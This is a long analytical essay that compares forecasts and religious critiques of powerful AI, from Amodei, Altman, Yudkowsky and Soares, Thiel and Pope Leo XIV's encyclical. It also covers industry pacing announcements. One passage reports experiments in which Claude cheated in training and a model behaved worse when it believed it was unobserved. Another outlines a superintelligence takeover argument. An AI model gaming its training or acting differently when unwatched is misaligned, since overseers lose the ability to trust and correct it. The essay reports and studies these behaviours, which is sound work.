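Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. To estimate what it could achieve, he asks how much extra intelligence helps with each kind of problem. More pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes, and a data centre full of geniuses would face similar limits, because cells take time to grow, particle physicists lack data, and drug trials have to follow the law. He therefore rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in days.

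Biology is his main example. He thinks about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and could have made many of them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He infers that much more talent could produce such discoveries ten times as fast, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. The inference is reasonable but loose, because scientists who make one great discovery tend to get the best laboratories and students, which would also help explain why they make another.

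Some of his forecasts go further than the method supports. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he suggests that AI could double it again to 150. As he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in a rich country, so a second doubling would require drugs that slow ageing itself. He also notes that it might be impossible to confirm such a doubling within the decade. In his economic "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would approach China's level of about $13,000 only at the end of that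 period.

He is less confident about politics, because AI may help dictators, through propaganda and surveillance, at least as much as it helps democrats. He wants democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and use it to isolate their adversaries until those adversaries give up competing. He hopes this might bring about an "eternal 1991". If the Chinese government read this, it would have good reason to expect permanent defeat, and the prospect of such a defeat drives the security dilemma that Kissinger and his co-authors described.

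Altman relies on a simpler mechanism. AI speeds up AI research, the value it creates pays for more data centres, and eventually robots build more robots, so the cost of intelligence falls towards the cost of electricity. He forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Unlike Kurzweil, who gave the singularity a date, Altman thinks it is already happening bit by bit and will feel manageable to those living through it.

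Altman opens his essay by claiming that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. According to general relativity, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the boundary, which suits his reassuring tone, but they could no longer avoid what lies at the centre.

Altman proposes solving alignment and then spreading superintelligence widely, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. He gives no method for solving alignment, and doesn't say what companies should do if they can build superintelligence before it is solved. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks him for sharing his thoughts but accuses him of offering comfort when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

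### Destruction

Yudkowsky and Soares think the default is that everyone dies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not design an AI's aims. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its aims off the numbers.
2. Training a system towards a goal does not reliably make it want that goal. Evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, and they invented contraception.
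3. A superintelligence with strange aims would have little reason to keep people alive. It could use the same matter and energy for something else, and people might build a rival to it.
4. It would win any conflict. A novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict a single move.
5. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

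They give no date because they think the outcome is easier to predict than the timing, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They want the major powers to ban further work towards superintelligence. Under their proposal, inspectors would monitor anyone with more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and governments would be ready to destroy a data centre used to break the ban.

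Amodei denies that theory alone can show disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. He is answering an older argument, that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks pessimists mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof. He also thinks real models are not single-minded, because they learn many humanlike characters from text and later training mostly selects among them. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the claim that training produces strange aims, and on this Amodei is closer to them than his criticism of pessimists suggests. He thinks an AI might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because it has concluded that it is playing a video game.

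Anthropic's experiments offer some support to both sides. Its researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, decided that it must be a "bad person", and became destructive in other ways. The researchers fixed this by inviting it to cheat, so that cheating no longer conflicted with being good. Training had produced a strange result, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and a change of wording corrected it, but only because somebody had noticed the problem. In another experiment, researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated, and it behaved worse.

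The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether engineers can learn enough from the failures of weaker systems to handle much stronger ones. There is no direct evidence on this, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and the book's title is more certain than its argument justifies. But the case for drastic action doesn't require certainty. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 800 million deaths, several times the number killed in all the wars of the twentieth century.

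### A dangerous passage to maturity

Amodei took the phrase "technological adolescence" from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived theirs. He imagines 50 million geniuses appearing in one country around 2027. He says a national security adviser should fear AI with hostile aims, terrorists, dictators, mass unemployment alongside extreme wealth, and unforeseen side effects.

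Amodei is warier than Altman of giving everyone access to AI because of the risk of terrorism. He argues that killing on a large scale takes both ability and motive, which seldom go together. Someone who could make a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who would like to kill millions lack the skill, which AI could supply. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. An attack could still be unlikely, since three times a tiny chance is still small, and Amodei accepts that most disturbed people may lack the patience. But if only one user in ten million wanted to start a plague, a service with a billion users would have a hundred such people.

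The metaphor of growing up has its problems. Most adolescents become adults just by staying alive, and traditional rites of passage are guided by elders who went through them. Humanity has no such elders, which is why Sagan's astronomer wants to ask the aliens how they survived. The metaphor also spreads responsibility across the whole species. Amodei writes that survival will depend on "our character and our determination as a species", but most people have no say in when Anthropic trains its next model.

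He also called the passage "inevitable" and the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian states would carry on. Anthropic justifies its existence in much the same way. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the company describing its work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. But acting on this premise helps make it true, because every strong new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry.

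Amodei tells all three stories, promising abundance, warning of extinction and hoping for maturity. Altman has also told more than one. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and later that year he helped found OpenAI. Yudkowsky moved in the opposite direction. In 2000 he co-founded his institute, then called the Singularity Institute, to bring about superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Moving between the stories is easy because they share the premise that AI will soon be powerful enough to remake the world. Rapid progress in AI is evidence for that premise, but it does not show which story is right.

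### Amodei on prophets and doomers

Amodei objects to religious language about AI, whether hopeful or fearful. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he complains about company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and calls it dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms". In *The Adolescence of Technology* he also criticizes "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He thinks some of the least sensible voices got the most attention in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and provoked a backlash that made AI risk a partisan issue.

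He does not entirely follow his own advice. *Machines of Loving Grace* ends by calling the future it describes "a thing of transcendent beauty", and he expects many people to weep when they see it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that survival depends partly on "our spirit and our soul". In his defence, most of the text before these passages is forecasts, mechanisms and admissions of doubt, and an atheist can call something transcendent. Scholars of religion disagree about whether such stories are religious in substance as well as in style. Readers cannot check a claim about humanity's soul as they could a forecast about cancer, because no observation would show that humanity had passed or failed a test of its soul.

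### A church, a demon and the Antichrist

Some people in the industry have used religious language deliberately. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on driverless cars at Google and Uber, set up a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its founding papers said its purpose was to worship a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He told Wired in 2017 that there was no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he did not mean a god who causes hurricanes. He thought people would inevitably lose control of the planet to such a being, and he wanted a peaceful handover in which it saw them as "its beloved elders". He offered little reason to think that worship would influence how the machine felt about people. He closed the church at the end of 2020, gave its funds of about $175,000 to a civil rights organisation, and announced its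 revival in 2023.

Elon Musk wrote that Levandowski belonged on a list of people who must not be allowed to develop superintelligence. At MIT in October 2014, Musk had said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon, and he called for regulation. The comparison expresses the worry about overconfidence well, but it is not evidence that AI is uncontrollable. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

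The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, argues that warnings of catastrophe could lead to tyranny. He explained the core of this argument to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in June 2025, then gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco that September and October. Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI could cause a catastrophe. But he argues that frightened people will want somebody to stop dangerous research everywhere, which only a world government could do. Such a government would have no rival and nobody could flee from it, so a tyranny might last indefinitely. In his first letter to the Thessalonians, Paul warns that destruction will come while people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel treats those words as the Antichrist's slogan. He concludes that a modern Antichrist would win power by talking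 constantly about disaster, and he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

The worry about tyranny is reasonable even without the Antichrist. Wright shares it, and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would need inspectors with access to computers in every country. The claim that fear will lead to world government is weaker, since eighty years of fearing nuclear war have produced arms-control treaties but no world state. Unrestrained development could also lead to tyranny. Amodei fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship" under whichever state gets far enough ahead in AI. Douthat made a related point when he suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful. Thiel answered that he did not think that was what he was doing.

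Wolfgang Palaver, a Catholic theologian at Innsbruck, is an especially awkward critic for Thiel because Thiel drew on his work. Palaver had studied the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt was fascinated by the *katechon*, the unnamed restrainer of the "man of lawlessness" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, and he preferred a world of hostile states to a united one. Palaver wrote about these ideas as a warning. He thinks a power that holds back chaos by force is inherently violent, so a Christian should not treat it as an ideal.

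Older theology also gives Thiel's reading little support. Augustine, discussing the restrainer in *The City of God*, admitted that he did not know what Paul meant. The word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the letters of John, which say that many antichrists have already come and identify them by their denial of Christ, not by their views on regulating technology. None of this refutes Thiel's politics, but he has to defend his argument about world government without relying on scripture.

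### Words and conduct in late 2026

During 2026 Amodei partly reversed his position on slowing AI development. In January he allowed for a "slight moderation" if export controls held back authoritarian states. In June he wrote that the measures he had supported until then were "not enough". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer, though he still expected progress to "seem fast".

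Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and adds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company in the lead can gain from a rule that freezes everyone's position, which gives outsiders a reason to want control over the rule but does not show that slowing down is a mistake. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, who welcomed Anthropic's earlier temporary changes of pace but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry.

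On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He then announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more, to work on the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects including alignment.

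In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces a passage from the essay saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week pause would use up nearly half of it. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have doubted that the delay would matter, or they may have valued a reputation for caution.

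Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants this wait to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and he proposes a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability, as Häggström supposes they might, the voluntary waits would add up to 84 days and the legal ones to between 12 and 18 months. The real delay could be shorter, because Anthropic could continue the research with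 its older models during each wait.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles for legislation: the longer legal wait, risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei still opens his essays by asserting, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This criticism is fair, since Amodei himself warns against prophecies of salvation.

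Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could loosen over time, and said that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. This is a large change from *The Gentle Singularity*, where Altman planned to solve alignment and then make superintelligence as cheap and common as possible. If alignment does not guarantee control, that plan needs another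 step before superintelligence becomes widespread.

The proposal requires less of OpenAI than Amodei's announcement required of Anthropic, because it depends on rival companies agreeing to shared standards. Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought a leading AI company's chief executive worrying about the speed of AI belonged in a satirical newspaper. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a threshold that a company cannot pass without proving its safeguards would be a real limit if somebody enforced it. But Altman and Brockman would have to say where the thresholds lie and who judges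 the proof.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word of a text. A lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it is an odd way to compare machines with people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even a small version of GPT-3, though nobody would have called that model superintelligent.

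## The Catholic argument about idolatry, Babel and the limits of machines

Comparing how well machines and people predict text makes sense only if both are doing the same kind of thing, and the Catholic Church teaches that they are not. *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note by two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved, gives the Church's reasons. Pope Leo XIV took the argument further in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented in May 2026. An encyclical is an open letter in which a pope teaches with authority but without claiming to be infallible.

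Pope Francis spoke of an "epochal change", and the note places AI at the heart of it. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, said at the launch that his namesake Leo XIII had faced an "epochal turning point" in 1891, when he wrote the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* about factory workers. Leo XIV thought AI was a change of similar size, with "perhaps even greater consequences", but he does not think the outcome is settled. Czerny (2026), in *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, told the same audience that AI's direction "is not written into the technology itself". Leo XIV defends slowing AI's spread as a form of care for humanity, whereas in January Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology untenable.

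### Intelligence in a whole person

Computer scientists usually call a machine intelligent if it does things that would take intelligence in a human being. The Vatican objects that this definition covers only the performance of tasks. Its own account comes from Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reasoning step by step, as in checking a long proof, from grasping a truth directly, as in seeing that a whole is bigger than its part. In Catholic teaching, body and soul also form a single nature, so people think as living bodies with a history, and they learn largely through one another. On this view, an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset can teach them something that no machine working only with data could learn.

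Part of this contrast is already weakening. The note describes AI as lacking a physical body, but engineers now put AI models into robots that learn from cameras and touch. Perhaps in anticipation of such problems, the note adds in a footnote that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". No test result could refute that, so AGI could arrive without contradicting the Church's main claim. Evidence could overturn some of the note's other claims, such as that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment".

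The distinction is meant to protect people. If intelligence is only performance, and worth depends on intelligence, then people who perform badly are worth less. The Vatican instead grounds dignity in the teaching that God made every person in his image. That includes the unborn, the unconscious and the suffering old, as well as the newborn babies and severely disabled people whose dignity Kissinger's last book leaves in doubt. The disadvantage is that an atheist needs some other reason to accept that everyone has dignity, though this may matter less in practice than it seems. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported in the 1940s that people of opposed beliefs could agree on a list of human rights as long as nobody asked them why.

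### Idols that speak

According to paragraphs 104 and 105 of the note, some scientists and futurists expect AGI to bring unimaginable advances, while people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning. The note argues that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry. AI may be more seductive than the idols mocked in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or seems to. Since people made AI and trained it on their own words, they would be worshipping themselves, and would end up enslaved to their own work.

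Hardly anyone literally worships AI, and Levandowski's church closed after five years. The Vatican also weakens its case by pointing out that AI is fallible and only "a pale reflection of humanity", since a future system might make fewer mistakes than any person. The argument doesn't depend on AI's flaws. For a believer, the golden calf would have been an idol however capable it was, because people made it.

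The argument about idolatry also has a secular version. People can come to see a machine that speaks fluently and is often right as an authority on how to live, even though its skill at answering gives it no right to decide. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary reliance. The note's discussion of companionship offers a practical test, welcoming AI that helps people form real relationships but not AI that replaces those relationships. A lonely widower's use of a chatbot would pass if he practised conversation with it before joining a club, but not if he stayed at home with it for years.

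### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo organises his encyclical around two building projects. In Genesis, people with a single language build a tower to heaven to make a name for themselves, and God confuses their speech. In the book of Nehemiah, the Jews rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem, with different families and trades repairing different stretches. *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled* (Field, 2026) quotes Leo's description of a "Babel syndrome", which combines "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak" with the pretence that a single language, even a digital one, can turn everything about a person into data. Leo uses Jerusalem to represent work that everyone shares, and Babel to represent what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, in which efficiency, control and profit decide personal, social and economic questions.

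In *RTMH*, his long commentary on the encyclical, Mowshowitz could not tell from the contrast whether Babel was wrong because it defied God or because it was badly planned. Readers pointed out that Leo, who belongs to the Augustinian order, was probably drawing on Augustine's two cities, one built on love of self and one on love of God. Mowshowitz accepted this but still wanted to know which way of building works.

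The biblical answer is more complicated than Leo's. Nehemiah was a governor with letters and timber from the Persian king. He told hostile neighbours that they had no share in Jerusalem, finished the wall in 52 days, and later beat some of the men who had married foreign women. Leo said at the launch that the walls do not justify "closures or divisions", which is a fair use of the metaphor but doesn't fairly represent the whole book. The story suggests that shared work can go quickly when somebody has the authority to organise it, and Leo says much less about who should have that authority over AI.

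### What Leo thinks machines lack

Leo reaches AI only in paragraph 97. In the next paragraph he warns that anything said about AI may soon be out of date, and that even its designers understand it poorly. He describes current systems as more "cultivated" than "built", which is accurate, and Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from the same fact.

Leo is far more confident in paragraph 99, where he writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, have no moral conscience and "do not understand what they produce". Mowshowitz complains that Leo asserts much of this without evidence. The claims are also hard to reconcile with paragraph 98, since people who don't know what is happening inside a system can't rule out much by examining it. But Leo is reasoning from a doctrine about what persons are, not from an examination of the systems, and readers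 who reject the doctrine will find little else in the paragraph to persuade them.

His claims are of several kinds, and they need different evidence.

| Leo's claim about AI | What could test it |
|---|---|
| It has no body | Observation; some robots already run on AI models |
| It feels no joy or pain | No agreed test; the answer depends on a theory of consciousness |
| It does not understand what it produces | New problems can test the ability, but not whether there is any experience of understanding |
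| It does not judge good and evil | Blind comparisons can test its verdicts, but not whether it has a conscience |
| It adapts statistically, without inner growth | Tests can show whether it learns lastingly from mistakes, but not whether it matures |
| It bears no responsibility | No experiment; this is a moral and legal question |

The word "understand" causes the most trouble. In November 2026 the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge found with Claude. Claude's part in that proof shows understanding in the sense that a mathematics examiner cares about. Leo could accept this without revising the encyclical, because he means something that only a being with relationships and a spiritual life can have. In ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026), a guide to the encyclical with a podcast discussion, Tim Hwang of the Institute for Christian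 Machine Intelligence compares the two senses to a lowercase and an uppercase word. John-Clark Levin, an AGI researcher, replies that most people will not notice the difference. If they hear that AI understands nothing, they may conclude that it cannot do dangerous things that require understanding in a human. The encyclical could have met this serious practical objection with one more sentence.

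At the encyclical's launch, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of its models, described findings that seemed to conflict with Leo's claim about feelings. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, said his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and added that he did not know what this meant. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said this flatly contradicted paragraph 99. Mowshowitz thinks Leo is wrong about machine minds but saw no logical contradiction. A state can affect a model's behaviour as fear would, for instance by making it more cautious when a user threatens it, whether or not the model feels anything. The 2025 footnote had already allowed for this by calling such intelligence "functional".

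Not all the cardinals were so certain. Czerny told the audience that whether the most advanced systems have consciousness or conscience (Italian uses *coscienza* for both) is a serious question that "remains open to various interpretations". Levin thinks Leo must have approved this signal in advance, which is plausible but a guess. Philosophers also tend to be more cautious than Leo. *SSE Riga Associate Professor Dmitrijs Kravcenko on §99 of Magnifica Humanitas* cites David Chalmers, who concluded that the language models of the time were probably not conscious but that the case against more advanced ones would be much weaker. A 2023 report on AI consciousness likewise found no conscious systems but "no obvious technical barriers" to building one. Leo may well be right about the systems he has seen, but nobody has the evidence to extend his denial to every future machine.

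### Who chooses the morality

In paragraph 107 Leo argues that even if engineers solved the technical problem of alignment and could give an AI whatever values they liked, a few companies would choose the values that billions of people meet every day. Those values would become the "invisible infrastructure" of the systems. He concludes that making AI more moral is not enough while only a few people decide what counts as moral. Mundie hoped to draw a shared morality out of human culture and build it into machines, but Leo wants people to debate it openly first and politics to slow things down enough for them to do so.

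Mowshowitz calls this obstruction, because "communities" usually means whichever organised groups turn up to object. Obstruction is a real danger, as it has been for housing in California. But at present the alternative is for a company to decide. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic took advice on Claude's constitution from some Catholic clergy, including Bishop Paul Tighe, a leading author of the 2025 note. It rightly says that this hardly amounts to consulting the public.

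Leo can be read as claiming that people are entitled to know which values an AI system has and to contest them. He cannot mean that the morality of the many is correct, because the Church does not think that votes decide right and wrong. It would not accept an AI that recommended euthanasia because most people approved. The claim about entitlement is more modest, and better. Leo also asks that someone answer for each decision a system makes and that people be able to challenge it. Mowshowitz replies that nobody can make an AI's reasoning fully transparent, any more than a human mind's. But courts hold judges accountable without reading their minds, by requiring reasons and allowing appeals to a different judge.

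In paragraph 110, Leo says that people must "disarm" AI. At the launch he compared this to nuclear disarmament, but he means more than weapons. He wants to end the race for stronger algorithms and bigger datasets, and he defines disarming partly as "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern", which is aimed at companies as much as at states. ChinaTalk's writer, a Catholic who otherwise defends the encyclical, was surprised that the race got only one paragraph, since laboratories and governments use it to justify so much of what Leo criticises. The paragraph offers no answer to an American official who believes that China will carry on regardless. Leo is much more specific about war. He says it is "not permissible" to leave lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines, and that an identifiable person must answer for each one.

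### From human limits to human dignity

In paragraphs 115 to 128 Leo criticises transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death, and posthumanism, which looks forward to merging with machines or giving way to them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. All people have limits. They fall ill, grow old, depend on others and die.
2. Compassion, generosity and wisdom often grow out of meeting those limits, in oneself or in other people.
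3. A person's worth comes from God and does not depend on ability.
4. A society that treats human beings as something to perfect will find it easier to see some lives as "less useful, less desirable or less worthy".
5. Technology should therefore serve people as they are, and nobody should expect it to save them from being human.

If the third premise is true, no technology can reduce anyone's dignity, so the danger in the fourth must be that people stop respecting it. That claim about how societies behave has some historical support. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century under laws meant to improve the population. But medicine also removed many human limits in that century, and rich countries passed their strongest laws for disabled people towards the end of it. Wanting to improve human beings seems most dangerous when officials decide who needs improving.

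Leo does not deny that people long for more than an ordinary life, but he thinks they can become more than human only through grace, which in Catholic teaching is God's free gift of a share in his own life. ChinaTalk quotes Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who said at the launch that devices give joy at first, "and shortly afterward the void returns". Mowshowitz finds it "pretty rich" for a pope who promises eternal life in heaven to say that being finite does not diminish anyone. Leo could answer that he objects to the means, because nobody can buy grace or needs talent to receive it, whereas an upgrade may go to whoever can pay. This answer works only for people who believe in grace. For everyone else, the argument against transhumanism depends on the second and fourth premises.

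### A cure, a longer life and a wiser adviser

A cure for a disease is the easiest case. In late 2023 regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits the patient's own blood cells. Illness may teach compassion, but the Church runs thousands of hospitals and does not keep people ill to teach it, and Leo praised technologies "capable of alleviating immense suffering". So the second premise can only be a reason not to despise people who are still ill, not a reason to withhold a cure. The fourth premise matters more when a society reduces a condition by having fewer people born with it. Denmark offers screening to every pregnant woman, and more than nine in ten of those who learn that the fetus has Down's syndrome end the pregnancy. Leo would see this as proof of his point, but others would say that parents are judging what they can cope with rather than what a life is worth.

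Leo's argument is harder to apply to life extension. Amodei suggests that AI might double life expectancy to 150, and Leo's argument does not clearly forbid this. The Church did not object the last time life expectancy doubled, and someone aged 140 could still fall ill, need help and die. Leo can still reject the belief that more years would satisfy the longing that religion addresses.

His worry about inequality is more concrete. If a treatment cost $100,000 a year, giving it to eight billion people would cost $800 trillion a year, about seven times what the world economy produces in that time. Only a minority could have it, and old dictators would be among the first. But prices can fall a long way. Campaigners and generic manufacturers forced the yearly price of HIV drugs down from more than $10,000 in 2000 to less than $100 later. This supports Leo's politics, but it is a poor argument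 for giving up the research.

The third case is a machine that gives better moral advice than people do. Suppose that over ten years those who followed its advice treated their families and employees better, as judged by those families and employees. The claim that AI cannot replicate moral discernment would then be false in every sense anyone could check. Leo also fears that mercy will disappear when algorithms decide who deserves help. Mowshowitz answers that AI can already take mercy into account better than a rule book can, and better machines would strengthen this reply. He adds that strict rules often protect the poor, who lack influential friends.

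Yet Leo's account of dignity would still hold, because it never made dignity depend on how well a person reasons about morality. Catholics have also long taken advice from confessors wiser than themselves while remaining responsible for what they do. The practical risk is that people who always receive good advice lose the habit of judging for themselves, and then cannot tell when the advice is wrong. This concern is close to Kant's warning and does not depend on theology.

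### An AI company at the launch

The National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* (2026) observed that Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, and that he did so beside Olah, a 33-year-old atheist from the technology industry. Olah began by admitting that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named commercial pressure, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and asked for critics whom those incentives cannot sway. He wanted the Church's help with three questions: how to share AI's gains with poor countries, what a flourishing life would look like alongside such machines, and what the machines are. He was blunter than Leo on the first question, saying that AI might displace labour on a very large scale and that no mechanism exists for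 sharing the gains globally.

Corey Quinn called the encyclical "the single greatest act of vendor lobbying I have ever seen" (quoted in Willison 2026). Field also saw a strategic move by Anthropic, which markets itself as the trustworthy AI company, had spent months fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use, and might now help shape what the Vatican recommends next. A Vatican official, however, told the National Catholic Reporter that the invitation was unusual and showed how seriously Leo takes engaging with the world. Levin thinks the Church was honouring a scientist who founded a field of research, not a company. The Church had worked with the industry before, when Microsoft and IBM signed its Rome Call for AI Ethics.

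The encyclical's text only partly supports Quinn. Paragraph 98 sounds much like Anthropic's account of how models "grow", and the rule about lethal decisions suited the company in its quarrel with the Pentagon. But Leo also includes passages that a lobbyist would have wanted removed. He attacks private control of AI's values and the race that Anthropic was then winning, and he denies outright what Olah's team thinks worth investigating. Despite its headline, UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) praises Leo for breaking with "criti-hype", meaning dire warnings about a technology that serve as publicity for it. Anthropic gained from the occasion regardless of what Leo wrote, because photographs of its co-founder shaking hands with the Pope reached far more people than paragraph 107 did.

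### The silence on AGI

Levin had been lobbying the Vatican about AGI for a year. He works for Kurzweil Technologies, Ray Kurzweil's research company, and had met Leo before he became pope, when, as Robert Prevost, he visited Levin's school. *The race to AGI-pill the pope* (Hart, December 2025) describes how Levin gathered about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests, whom he half-jokingly calls the "AI Avengers". They asked the Vatican to hold a formal scientific consultation on AGI, as Francis had done on climate change. Levin argued that treating AGI as a sub-topic of AI was like studying the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny. That November he got a place at a papal audience, but officials merged two groups and he lost his chance to speak to Leo. He gave a one-page letter to a secretary instead.

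The encyclical mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) compares parts of it to an AI ethics paper from 2022 and notes that the Vatican had done better before. The Vatican's 2025 note discussed AGI and said that the risk of machines threatening humanity's survival "demands serious attention", though it considered malicious people a more pressing danger. Leo's adviser Paolo Benanti had also called for oversight of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Field he wished Leo had taken the possibility more seriously. Ball wanted the Church to consider what people should do once they are no longer the smartest beings on the planet.

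Mowshowitz argues that Leo never considers what happens when AI is much smarter than people because paragraph 99 denies that AI can be a mind, which leads Leo to treat it as a mere tool. Leo does omit the question, but probably not for this reason. The 2025 note denied machine thought just as firmly and still discussed extinction. Denying that AI has a mind also doesn't rule out the danger, because a chess program can beat a grandmaster without experiencing anything, and a system that felt nothing could still take control of a power grid. Leo could therefore have added a warning about superintelligence without changing paragraph 99.

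Aaron Fulkerson, who runs a data-security company, thought Pope Leo XIV had identified the larger risk, that one or two laboratories might become the "cognitive infrastructure" of every industry. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, objected to the encyclical and warned instead against giving governments sweeping power. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Häggström regretted that Leo had missed some of the risks but welcomed the Church as a possible ally against reckless companies.

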